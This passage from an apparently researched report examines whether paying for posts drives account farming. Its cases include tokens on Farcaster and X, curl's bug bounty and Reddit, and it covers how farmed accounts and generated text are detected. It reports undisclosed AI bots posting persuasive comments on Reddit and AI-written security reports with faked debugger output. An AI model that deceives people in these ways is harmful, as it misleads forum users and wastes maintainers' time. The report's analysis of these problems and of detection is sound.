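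### Upvotes and awards without a price

Some of the strongest evidence is about rewards with no market price, such as upvotes and awards, because researchers can give them out at random. With enough people in each group, random assignment makes the groups similar, so researchers don't need to match participants.

Jiang found that a single anonymous upvote on Stack Overflow made users more likely to answer another question, without lowering the quality of their answers. The upvote raised the number of answers they wrote within three weeks by about 6%, and recipients cast about 5% more upvotes than other users.

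On Wikipedia, volunteers give one another "barnstars" as thanks for good work. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave barnstars to editors chosen at random from the most productive 1%. Recipients were 60% more productive than similar editors who got none, and six times as likely to receive more barnstars from other users.

*How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* reports an experiment in which researchers gave Reddit's Gold Award to randomly chosen users. Recipients posted more often, but their new posts were more similar to their earlier ones. An earlier summary of the study, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), calls awards a "double-edged sword". The later version is more positive, because the effects were greatest among new members, whose posts are generally more original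 to begin with. The study measured originality by comparing the wording of posts, so it can't show whether they became more useful or accurate.

Recipients could not exchange that version of Gold for cash, according to Sherwood News' *Reddit starts paying creators for posts as social-media platforms incentivize content* (2023). It came with a Reddit Premium subscription, so it had some practical value, but a farm couldn't sell Gold as it could sell a token.

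Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, studied the effects of Gold and unusually high scores using 11 million Reddit posts from four months. They matched users who got this feedback with similar users who didn't. The recipients went on to post about 2% more per day, their posts scored 57% higher, and moderators removed about 2% fewer of their posts per day.

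The removals are useful evidence because they depend on moderators' judgement, not votes. But nobody assigned these rewards at random. Someone whose post does well may do well again because they are getting better at writing for the forum, or because they bought votes for both posts.

The token studies may not isolate the effect of money, because a tip also shows a writer that somebody liked their post. The median amount people received in DEGEN tips on Farcaster was 19 cents. If an upvote with no cash value can get people to answer more questions, recognition might explain much of the effect of a 19-cent tip. An experiment could separate the effects of money and recognition by giving some people tokens they can sell and others tokens they can't, as Reddit could have done with Moons.

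### Quantity, quality and bots

The table shows how the main studies measured quantity and quality and what they reported about automation. The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the rewards differed in size and the researchers counted different things.

| Reward | Study | Quantity | Quality | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on Farcaster | Yang and colleagues | More posts after four of eight rewards | More likes after two rewards, but no rise in reposts | Two bots sent most HIGHER tips, but the study didn't test whether rewards attracted bots |
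| Tokens with unstable prices on Steemit | Chen, Fan and Liao | More posts | Lower | No result reported |
| Imaginary tokens | Alizadeh and colleagues | More willingness to share news | More sharing of false news, and an even larger rise for true news | Not relevant to a survey |
| Airdrops to programmers | *Just Trading Opportunists?* | Outsiders' share of code changes up 13 points | Unclear, because the pre-trend test failed | No sign of farming from how long people stayed |
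| Cash for stock articles | Chen, Hu and Huang | 68.8% more articles, or 43.2% after matching | No change in accuracy | No result reported |
| Cash for reviews | Khern-am-nuai and colleagues | More new reviewers, but less activity from existing ones | Lower overall | No result reported |
| An upvote on Stack Overflow | Jiang | About 6% more answers | Stable | No result reported |
| Gold on Reddit | *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* | Longer and more frequent posts | Closer to the writer's earlier posts | No result reported |
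| Barnstars on Wikipedia | Restivo and van de Rijt | 60% higher productivity | More awards from other users | No result reported |

None of these studies directly measured whether a reward attracted bots. The bots on Farcaster were giving out tokens, and their presence doesn't indicate how many other bots were collecting them. Posting there may have risen because people wrote more, because farms generated more posts with their software, or both.

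On Farcaster, new accounts and wallet links jumped around the time of airdrop announcements and popular token launches, while cuts in the registration fee from $7 to $2 made little visible difference. Tokens therefore probably attracted accounts, but the researchers didn't check how many belonged to farms, and free tokens attract genuine users too.

The usual methods are badly suited to finding accounts that farms open to collect a reward. A before-and-after comparison needs users who were active before the reward, and these accounts have no earlier activity. Researchers who assign awards at random also tend to choose people who already contribute.

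Researchers could instead assign rewards to whole communities. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) recruited 520 Americans and randomly assigned them to six private Reddit communities for four weeks, to test whether incentives or social norms would make participation more equal. A similar test of tokens would need communities that anyone could join, because a farm can't enter an experiment that admits only recruited participants.

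## Does farming stop when the payment stops?

Researchers have rarely given rewards to some communities and withheld them from others, but companies sometimes stop paying for posts. If people farm a site for the money, farming should fall when the payments stop. Within weeks of each other in early 2026, X cut off apps that paid its users in tokens, and the developers of curl, a data-transfer program, stopped paying people who reported security flaws in it.

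Farming may continue for a while after the payments stop, because farms can put their existing accounts to other uses. They will probably stop creating new accounts before they stop using the old ones.

### Tokens for posts on X

InfoFi ("information finance") refers to apps that paid people in tokens for posting on X about crypto projects. According to AlexaBlockchain, the apps collected posts and replies in bulk through X's API, the interface that lets outside software collect data from the site. They then measured how much engagement the posts attracted and used the results to calculate what they owed each user.

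Yu Hu founded Kaito, the leading InfoFi app, in 2022. Its Yaps scheme ranked users on leaderboards and rewarded those who ranked high enough. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, 200,000 people a month posted for Kaito, and its partners distributed $72.3 million to creators. Split equally among 200,000 people, that would be about $360 each, but rewards depended on rank.

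Engagement is easy to fake. If an app counts replies, two users can look popular by replying to each other's posts all day, and a language model can write the replies.

On 15 January 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site no longer allowed apps that reward people for posting. Bier blamed them for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). X had never made these payments, but it could stop them by cutting off the API, which the apps needed to read and score posts. Kaito closed Yaps and its paid leaderboards. Another platform, Xeet, stopped all its campaigns, according to Unchained.

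Some payments continued in another form. Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that Kaito replaced Yaps with a service that lets brands choose which creators to work with on X, YouTube and TikTok. The payments X had ended were open to anyone, which suits a farm with many accounts.

Hu said Kaito had spent a year trying stricter eligibility rules, higher thresholds and different incentives, but that low-quality posts and spam had "largely remained across the broader crypto space". Hu partly blamed other InfoFi apps, some of which had no thresholds. As Kaito's founder, Hu had good reason to play down the spam, so this is fairly good evidence that it was a real problem.

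### The surge of 9 January

News reports about the ban often mention a surge of automated posts six days earlier. The source is Ki Young Ju, chief executive of the data company CryptoQuant. In a 10 January X post reproduced by Live Bitcoin News, Ju wrote that bots had "generated 7,754,367 posts yesterday, up 1,224%". The count covers posts with crypto-related keywords. The total is about 13 times the earlier level, which must have been around 586,000.

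Ju didn't explain in the text of the message how CryptoQuant told bots from people, or mention InfoFi. Ju said the surge was why X's algorithm was suppressing posts about crypto. Later reports link the surge to InfoFi, including Spirkovski's, which says CryptoQuant made that attribution.

InfoFi had been paying people for months, so it doesn't easily explain a jump in a single day. Kaito's token had lost more than three-quarters of its value between February 2025 and just before the ban, so farms that followed its price should have been shrinking. But many projects worked with Kaito, and a generous new campaign by one of them could have caused the jump.

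Crypto users also had a reason to post in bulk that was unrelated to tokens. A rumour had spread that replying to hundreds of posts a day would help an account reach more people. According to Social Media Today, Bier said this had led to an influx of very short replies such as "gm" ("good morning").

### Did the ban reduce spam?

Nobody appears to have published a count of spam on X before and after the ban. Bier wrote that users' experience "should start improving soon", once the bots realised that nobody was paying them, but X doesn't seem to have reported whether it did.

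Even a clear fall in crypto posts after 15 January would be hard to interpret. X had just changed the algorithm that decides which posts people see, and many crypto users said the change had sharply cut their reach. The crypto market had also been slumping since October. The Defiant's *It's Not Just Crypto Twitter That's Dead* reports that the data company Santiment found mentions of cryptocurrency were falling across social media.

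A difference-in-differences study could avoid much of this problem by comparing posts about crypto projects that had paid through InfoFi apps with posts about similar projects that hadn't, since the slump and the new algorithm should have affected both. Knowing what happened to the accounts would also help, because some may have stopped posting while others may have started promoting something else or moved to another site.

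### X's own cash payments

X itself also paid users in ordinary money. From July 2023, it shared revenue with Premium subscribers who had at least 500 verified followers and 5 million views over three months. Mercante (2026) explains in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that users could earn this money even by copying other people's posts or deliberately provoking arguments.

In January 2026, X stopped paying for replies and began to base payments only on how often Premium users saw a post in their home feeds. Bier said that about half of all reply spam had come from people gaming the revenue-sharing program, who organised in Telegram groups, according to PPC Land. If that is right, X's payments caused about as much reply spam as everything else combined, including InfoFi's tokens. Bier didn't explain the estimate. X has little reason to exaggerate how much spam its own payments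 attract, although Bier gave the estimate while announcing a fix for the problem.

The two changes came so close together that either could have caused any fall in reply spam. X also more than doubled the pool of money for creators, as it announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026). Replies now earned nothing but other posts could earn much more, so farms had a reason to switch to those posts rather than leave X.

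Farming continued in other forms. By late March, X had let users restrict replies to one country or region, and Tech-ish (2026) was still describing an "engagement farming epidemic". In April, Bier complained that stolen reposts and clickbait were crowding out real creators. Social Media Today reported that X cut payments to accounts that mainly reposted other people's material and planned a permanent deduction for those that put "BREAKING" on every post. Such accounts were already earning money before January, so their activity doesn't prove that reply farms had changed tactics.

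X ended revenue sharing on 7 September and replaced it with a scheme that pays only for original work. The terms of X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026) bar people from earning from copied material or from posts they create or publish by automated means. It isn't yet clear whether farming has stopped, because the change is recent and X has published too little to tell.

The total number of posts doesn't show whether farming stopped either. X's parent company, SpaceX, reported about 350 million posts a day in May 2026, compared with the 500 million that X reported in 2023, according to Social Media Today. The earlier figure included 300 million quotes and reposts. SpaceX didn't break down the later one, so it isn't clear which kinds of posts declined, or why.

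### curl stops paying for security reports

The evidence from curl is better because people who understand the program read every report and decide whether it describes a real security flaw. The project offered a cash bounty of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. People sent reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many projects.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, said in a talk that about one in six security reports sent to the project used to be genuine, but by early 2026 it was more like one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Stenberg thought many people were sending machine-written reports in the hope of a reward. One report from May 2025 looked convincing and included output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function it blamed didn't exist in curl.

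As with the junk packages on npm, a tiny chance of payment can be enough to get people to send junk reports. If one junk report in 500 happened to describe a real flaw that paid $500, each would earn its sender a dollar on average, and a model can write one for much less.

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. The table shows what happened to the reports, using Stenberg's figures.

| Period | Cash reward | Where people sent reports | Number of reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
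|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15–16% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double the earlier rate | Fell to about 3–5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | About 15–16% |

February is hard to interpret because curl also moved its reports to GitHub that month. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, a weekly email, he said reports had become less frequent but some slop was still arriving. The decline might have been temporary, because people sending junk might not have found the new address yet.

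On 1 March, curl went back to HackerOne but still paid nothing for reports. This allowed a much better comparison with 2025, when people had used the same service. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were coming in about twice as fast as in 2025, and that the share of reports confirmed was back to its 2024 level or slightly above it.

### Did the money or the software make the difference?

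AI tools for finding flaws were improving in the same months. Stenberg thought that almost every report now involved AI, but that most were very good. Someone who asked a chatbot for a security flaw in 2025 might have got an invented one. With a better tool in 2026, the same person could get a real one without being any more careful.

While curl still paid for reports, its bounty attracted both good and bad AI-assisted work. In mid-December 2025, the project had three confirmed flaws waiting for publication, all found by people using AI tools, according to *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. The following week, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them, Stenberg wrote.

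The rise in the confirmed share doesn't prove that ending the bounty reduced junk, because the share can rise even when the number of unconfirmed reports does too. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and confirmed four. At twice the rate, it would receive 200 over a similar period in 2026, and at 15.5% it would confirm 31. Unconfirmed reports would have risen from 96 to 169. The share went up because people found many more real flaws, which ending a reward is unlikely to have caused.

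The evidence that junk declined is Stenberg's own judgement. He found that more of the failed reports than before described real bugs that weren't security risks. His judgement deserves some weight because he had spent much of the previous year reading slop and complaining about it.

When Stenberg asked around informally, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same improvement. It is unlikely that all of them had stopped paying for reports that winter. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member described a 600% increase in poor reports to a project that had never offered a bounty, so poor reports can surge without cash rewards.

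A fair test would check whether slop lasted longer at projects that kept their bounties than at similar ones that ended them.

### Reports keep coming without the cash

By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, called the reports' quality "way higher than ever before", but the volume was exhausting the people who had to check them. curl accepted no reports in July, and its maintainers enjoyed the rest. Stenberg (2026) was also on security teams that took no break, and saw little sign of reports slowing down there.

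Reports kept arriving in large numbers in the autumn. In October, curl released a version that fixed 22 security flaws, one of them among the worst in years. From 26 October, it asked people to report less serious flaws publicly on GitHub so more volunteers could help check them. Stenberg complained that AI tools were now combining curl's options in ways nobody would use in practice, and that people were eager to treat every small discrepancy as a security flaw. Such reports can waste the maintainers' time even when they are accurate.

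Reporters could still earn recognition. A confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws, and Stenberg advises reporters to say how they want to be credited. In February 2026, one person appealed to the organisation that oversees the catalogue because curl had refused to give a bug a number. It rejected the appeal in June. Stenberg preferred not to speculate about why the number mattered so much, but credit for a published flaw can help someone's career, much as a high Stack Overflow score can.

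In effect, curl switched from cash to a reward with no cash value. People then sent far more reports, so cash can't have been their only reason for sending them. But it may have been why some people sent invented ones.

### Losing good contributors

Ending payments on a site can also drive away people its operators want to keep. In *Time to Stop?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied a corporate platform that began paying people according to how much they contributed and later cancelled the payments. The researchers used quasi-natural experiments, which treat a change made for other reasons as though it were an experiment.

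*Time to Stop?* reports that people contributed more when payments began, with no significant change in quality. When the payments ended, contributions fell by more than they had risen, and quality fell too. The platform would apparently have had more contributions if it had never paid for them. This fits the versions of crowding out in which people's original motivation doesn't return once the payment ends.

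The first-stage result was different in a 2022 draft of the study. Quality fell when the payments began and fell further when they ended. The drop after cancellation is the more dependable result because it appears in both versions.

Average quality can fall because the best contributors leave or because those who remain take less care. A site owner might win back careless contributors more easily than those who have left. Zhang and colleagues found that people's responses depended on their motivation and their competence at work.

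A corporate platform probably has few farms, because an employer knows who its staff are and would notice one person using fifty accounts. The study therefore mainly shows how sincere contributors react, and their reaction makes it harder to test for farming on other sites by stopping payment. Suppose a public site gets 1,000 honest posts a week before it starts paying, then 1,100 honest posts and 500 farmed ones while it pays. When payment stops, the farms leave and honest posts fall to 900. The total drops by 700, so anyone who attributed the whole drop to farms would overestimate farming by 40%.

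### What a better test would need

Site owners could learn more by ending payments in stages, first in a randomly chosen half of their communities and three months later in the rest. During those three months, they could compare farming in the two halves, provided they changed nothing else, such as the ranking algorithm or where people submit posts. Reddit could have done this on a small scale when it closed Community Points, but it ended the scheme everywhere at once.

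Farms might simply move to the communities that still paid, so the owner would also have to check whether farming rose there.

If farming fell sharply where payments had stopped, without a matching rise elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that the money sustained it. If farming continued, the payments might still have started it. A farm that opened 1,000 accounts to collect tokens still has the accounts when the tokens stop, and it can rent them to an advertiser.

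## How well can farmed accounts and generated posts be detected?

Farms keep their accounts when the payments stop, so a site has to find those accounts to remove them. It can look at how an account behaves, how it connects to other accounts, or what it posts. Chatbots have made the text of posts a much less reliable clue, but farms still have to open accounts, collect votes and move money, which all leave traces.

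### How an account behaves

Software often votes and posts faster than people do. Votes on Steemit peaked six seconds after a post appeared, and two accounts on Moltbook published 4,999 posts within a minute. Reddit checks how quickly an account tries to write or post, among other signals, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. A site's operators can also see activity that readers can't, such as forty accounts signing up from one computer in a morning.

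These checks catch mass sign-ups and simple scripts. They work on both copied and generated posts because they don't depend on the wording. AI agents are harder than scripts to distinguish from people, since they can browse a site and respond to what they find there.

Honest users can look suspicious too. Hundreds of students may share one university's internet connection, and someone who pastes in a long reply will seem to type impossibly fast.

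Outside researchers can't see which devices or connections accounts use, and since 2023 Reddit has limited how much data they can collect for free. In *Karma Chameleons*, Floam (2025) points out that confirmed examples of malicious Reddit bots are scarce, apart from the Russian accounts that Reddit published. Researchers therefore label accounts by hand, which is slow and can build their assumptions into a detector. If they label only obvious bots, the detector may score well in tests and still miss less obvious ones.

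### Links between accounts

Accounts in a vote ring have to vote for one another, so a site can look for groups whose votes overlap more than chance would predict. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a week and two unconnected members each vote on 20 of them at random. They will share an average of 0.4 posts (20 × 20/1,000), so two accounts that share 15 deserve a closer look.

Real votes cluster on popular posts, which makes innocent overlap more common. If each member casts half of those 20 votes among the 50 most popular posts, any two will share about two of those posts on average. A detector has to allow for this, or it will flag people with ordinary tastes as a ring.

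Generated text has probably weakened detection based on voting patterns the least, because it doesn't change who voted for whom. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that methods based on account data and networks don't work against sophisticated bots that use AI. But they are mainly concerned with misinformation bots, which can talk with real users and build up ordinary-looking contacts. Accounts in a vote ring can't avoid links to each other, because they have to vote for each other.

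Token rewards provide another way to link accounts, because most blockchains are public and anyone can see if 200 accounts send their rewards to the same wallet. Researchers used blockchain records to match payments to votes on Steemit. A shared wallet isn't proof of a farm, though, because an exchange may collect many customers' deposits at one address. When a site pays cash, only the site and the payment companies can see where the money goes.

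### What the text can show

Detectors look for statistical traces in generated posts, because these posts rarely repeat earlier ones or follow a template. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is, since language models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from examples of human and generated writing. Developers can also give a model a watermark, a hidden pattern in its choice of words, but this only helps identify text from models that have one.

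Even a perfect detector of generated text wouldn't be a detector of farms, since sincere users use chatbots too and some farms only copy.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 1,000 posts out of 10,000 are generated, it flags 900 of those and 90 human posts, so 91% of its flags are right. If only 100 are generated, it flags 90 of those and 99 human posts, so only 48% are right. The percentage falls because there are fewer generated posts to find and more human ones to flag by mistake, even though the detector is just as accurate on each kind of post.

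If p is the share of posts that are generated, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

False alarms matter on Reddit, where a study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues suggested that about one in a hundred comments was machine-written. At that rate, if a detector caught every machine-written comment but wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, only about half of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 human comments, the rate Pangram claims for its own detector, about 99% of its flags would be right, even if it caught only 90% of machine-written comments.

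The same errors distort estimates of how much generated text there is. In the second example the detector flags 189 posts, or 1.89%, when the true share is 1%. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this:

(share flagged − f)/(t − f) = (1.89% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 1%

In their study of web pages, Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false alarms and missed detections. They list one other study that corrects only for false alarms and another that corrects for neither. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on similar text, and those rates can vary enormously.

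### How accurate are text detectors now?

Short generated posts are especially hard to detect. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three freely available detection methods on news, reviews and Wikipedia text, and on imitations by two small language models. They set each method to wrongly flag 5% of human passages. The best method, Binoculars, caught 59% of generated passages at 200 word pieces (roughly 150 English words), 29% at 100 word pieces and about 11% at ten.

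A cut-off chosen for long passages can also produce far more false alarms on short ones. A detector of this type averages a score over the whole passage, and averages over fewer words vary more. If the typical human score stays the same, a cut-off z standard deviations above it at length n₀ is only z√(n/n₀) standard deviations above it at length n. A cut-off that flags 1% of human passages at one length would then flag about 5% of those half as long and 12% of those a quarter as long. When Janga and Zhan applied Binoculars' cut-off for passages of 200 word pieces to human passages of ten word pieces, it flagged 29% of them instead of the intended 5%.

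Detection also depends on what the posts are about. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a detector made for social media on posts about disasters. It flagged 39.0% of the AI-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so it was little better than guessing. A Llama language model used as a judge did worse, flagging more human posts than AI-written ones.

The table applies the formula to these results.

| Test | Generated text flagged | Human text flagged | Flags that are right if 1 in 10 posts is generated | Flags that are right if 1 in 100 is |
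|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Binoculars, 200 word pieces (Janga and Zhan) | 59% | 5% | 57% | 11% |
| Binoculars, 10 word pieces (Janga and Zhan) | 11% | 5% | 19% | 2% |
| Social media detector, disaster posts (*CrisisFake*) | 39.0% | 37.8% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama as judge, disaster posts (*CrisisFake*) | 13.3% | 19.2% | 7% | 1% |

Commercial detectors seem to do much better on longer writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written. GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted essays it labelled as mixed. They couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know which later applicants had used AI.

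Detectors can also learn from more realistic examples. Trokhymovych and colleagues took 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages, and had models write replies in the style of the same users. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random generated message as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The Binoculars detector scored 0.67, and the best detector trained on the new examples scored 0.97.

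On real bots, however, the trained detectors scored only about 0.72, and Binoculars scored 0.55. The bots were Twitter accounts identified by posts that showed a model had written them. The trained detectors' drop from 0.97 suggests that much of what they had learned applied only to the models and sites in their training data.

A site can detect accounts that rely on generated posts more reliably by judging each account on many posts instead of one. For example, a site could investigate any account with at least three flags in ten posts. At the accuracy Binoculars achieved on 200-word pieces, this rule would catch 99% of accounts that post only generated text and 1% of human ones, if every flag were independent. But flags on one person's posts are not independent, because a detector that mistakes someone's ordinary style for a model's will keep making that mistake. Janga and Zhan cite studies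 in which detectors wrongly flagged people writing in a second language, and a site may wrongly flag all ten of such a person's posts.

### Reddit's record

Reddit's measures in 2026 focused more on accounts than on the text of posts. In March, when it was already removing about 100,000 accounts a day, it announced labels for permitted bots and human checks for suspicious accounts. According to Help Net Security, the labels distinguish apps built on Reddit's developer platform from other automated accounts, and Reddit asked developers to register their bots. A karma farm has no reason to register its bots, so the labels help readers recognise honest bots rather than dishonest ones. Accounts that fail a human check may face restrictions.

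According to PPC Land (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June that the site was blocking up to 23 million views of spam a day and cancelling nearly 2 million fake votes, but he did not explain how the systems worked. On 6 July, Reddit announced that it was using language models to find coordinated fake behaviour and was checking accounts from the moment they were opened. Its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter.

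Reddit also claimed a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam, but reports differ on the period it is measured against. A Bloomberg report in The Star compares the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares it with the previous three months. A fall from the previous quarter could be partly seasonal, since advertisers are busiest before Christmas.

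Reddit can count exposure only to spam that it eventually recognises. If farms switched to posts that its systems can't identify, measured exposure would fall even if users saw as much spam as before. The number of blocked views is also an estimate of how many views the spam would have had if it hadn't been blocked. If the 23 million views and the 25,000 posts and comments refer to the same material, that is as many as 920 views per item on average.

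Reddit hasn't said how many fake accounts it misses, how many real people it wrongly removes, or how many accounts pass its human checks. We can't work these out from the number of removals. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and still lost control of its site. The number of removals also rises each time a farm replaces a removed account and then loses the replacement.

Reddit could estimate how many fake accounts it misses by closely investigating a random sample of active accounts. It could also compare two detection methods that work independently. If one finds 1,000 fake accounts, the other finds 800, and 400 appear on both lists, the second method has found 40% of the first list. If it also finds 40% of all fakes, its 800 accounts imply a total of about 2,000, and neither method found about 600 of them. The real number would be higher if some fakes were hard for both methods to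 find.

Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025, The Star reports, though this figure covers every kind of rule-breaking. Their job became harder in 2025, when Reddit let users hide their posting histories, and moderators complained that bot farms were using the feature. Reddit's automated systems still have access to hidden histories, but a volunteer may not be able to check whether an account promotes the same product across the site.

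### The Zurich accounts

The University of Zurich's secret persuasion experiment also accidentally tested Reddit's defences, because the researchers knew how many accounts they had opened. They started with 34, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. The other 13 stayed active until the researchers told the moderators about them. The bots posted about 1,700 comments in total, in a forum that bans undisclosed AI.

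Reddit caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) but did not detect the operation behind them. The company said it hadn't known the experiment was happening, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It didn't explain how it had identified the 21 accounts, and Alpert and Adams (2025) note in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* that nobody has explained why the other 13 weren't caught.

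The timing suggests that Reddit's checks worked mainly on new accounts. The loss of 21 of 34 accounts in two weeks amounts to a ban risk of about 7% a day, and after that the risk seems to have been close to zero. The break-even formula for farms uses a constant risk. If the risk drops after the first weeks, surviving accounts are worth much more to a farm than the formula implies.

The 62% is not a reliable basis for estimating that Reddit as a whole misses about 60,000 accounts a day. One team ran all 34 accounts, so a single shared clue could have exposed most of the 21 that were caught. The surviving accounts also posted very little, apparently 10 to 15 comments a day between them, while the whole forum averaged about 7,000. Farms that post more, or have their accounts vote for one another, would give Reddit more to notice.

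### Who recommends the knives?

The Zurich researchers could identify their own accounts, an advantage that outsiders looking for paid promotion don't have. Peter Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, faced this problem in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*. Vijeh collected 51,129 comments from six Reddit forums about knives and looked for signs of paid recommendations. Sellers offer such recommendations openly, and one charged $9.99 for a comment and $699.99 for a hundred.

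Vijeh scored the 987 accounts that had written at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, giving more weight to those that kept naming the same one. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where people asked what to buy. To estimate what chance would produce, Vijeh shuffled the authors' names among the mentions 1,000 times. On average, those 49 accounts were credited with 7.9%, a difference of about 50 mentions out of 1,471. For one brand, they wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with an expected 8%.

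This shows that a few accounts were unusually active where recommendations could affect sales, but not that anybody paid them. An enthusiast who loves one brand, or an employee posting in their spare time, would leave the same pattern. The accounts' full histories didn't look like those of farmed accounts. The accounts were typically 4.5 years old and had been active in 66 forums, much like those in a comparison group.

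The result also depended on when Vijeh collected the comments. An earlier version of the data, with 21,673 comments, showed no clear difference from chance, because it missed many recommendations that people posted a day or two after the question. Reddit could investigate further by looking for shared devices or coordinated votes, but it can't normally see payments that companies make elsewhere.

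### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A site can ask users to show that they are real instead of searching for fakes. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a human who hasn't used the same proof for another account. It doesn't have to reveal the person's name.

Reddit is considering several checks that reveal different amounts about users, according to PPC Land (2026). A passkey requires a physical action, such as touching a fingerprint reader. It reveals almost nothing about the user, but one person can use it for many accounts. World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, uses biometrics to show that each user is a different person, and can do so without giving Reddit a name or an identity document. Huffman favours this option. Government ID gives the strongest link to a real identity, but Huffman called it the "least private" option, and Reddit intends to use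 it only where the law requires it. According to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*, the human checks may overlap with local age and identity rules.

Any scheme that limits each person to one proof has to keep some record of who has enrolled, to recognise anyone who tries again. The record may be a code rather than a photograph, and the site may receive only a yes or no. Users still have to trust the company that handles the scan, and they can't change their eyes or face after a leak as they could a password. Some Reddit users said they would leave if ID checks became compulsory.

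A strict limit of one account per person would also affect people who use a second account to ask about an illness or an abusive partner. Reddit encourages bot developers to keep separate accounts for their software and their own posts.

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people, but it puts the burden on those the detector wrongly flags. One Reddit user described losing an Instagram account that way and failing to recover it even after sending videos of herself. Reddit also plans to use user reports of suspected bots, which opponents could abuse to subject someone with unpopular views to repeated checks.

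Proof of personhood can't show who controls an account after the check. Someone can pass it and rent the account to a farm, just as vendors already sell fake accounts that have passed text-message checks. The farm then needs a different willing person for each account, which costs more than running a script.

In the earlier example based on Reddit's Moons, a farmed account made $1.46 a day after running costs and had to survive 3.4 days to repay its set-up cost. If a verified person charged $1 a day in rent, the account would make 46 cents a day and would have to survive almost 11 days. At $1.50 a day in rent, it would lose money however long it lasted. But if the token's price rose tenfold, the account would take in about $15 a day, and either rent would make little difference to the farm. A personhood check also doesn't stop a verified user from posting generated text all day on their own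 account.

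## Which reward designs reduce farming?

A site can make farming less profitable by changing how it gives out rewards. But most designs work only if a new account takes money or effort to open, or if the site trusts some accounts more than others. Either condition makes things harder for honest newcomers.

### Why a site can't simply rule out fake accounts

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why a computer network with nobody in charge can't stop one member from posing as many. A computer on such a network can confirm that two others are separate only by setting them a task that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. A machine ten times as powerful as the weakest member can therefore pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can pass as any number of them, because it can reuse its computing power for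 each test.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't stop people from creating multiple accounts. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, a group that controls ten accounts can admit as many more as it likes. On a network with 1,000 honest members who don't all test newcomers at the same time, even one weak machine could present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

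Douceur concludes that a large network needs a central authority to make sure each member has only one identity. A company like Reddit could act as that authority, but it would have to check who its users are. Requiring an email address isn't enough, because a farm with many addresses can still open many accounts.

People can also open new accounts to escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models a community whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. If members trusted every newcomer, someone could earn 2 points every round by cheating and returning under a new name. Established members can prevent this by sometimes cheating newcomers, so that anyone who starts again loses more than they gain.

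Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few members are malicious or make mistakes, a large community can't do much better than by distrusting newcomers. If newcomers replace a share α of the members each round, average earnings can't be much higher than 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with almost 1 if nobody could change names. With 10% turnover, distrusting newcomers lowers the community's earnings by about 5%. Some Reddit forums do something similar by blocking posts from accounts with little karma, including those of honest newcomers.

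### Why a neutral vote count isn't safe

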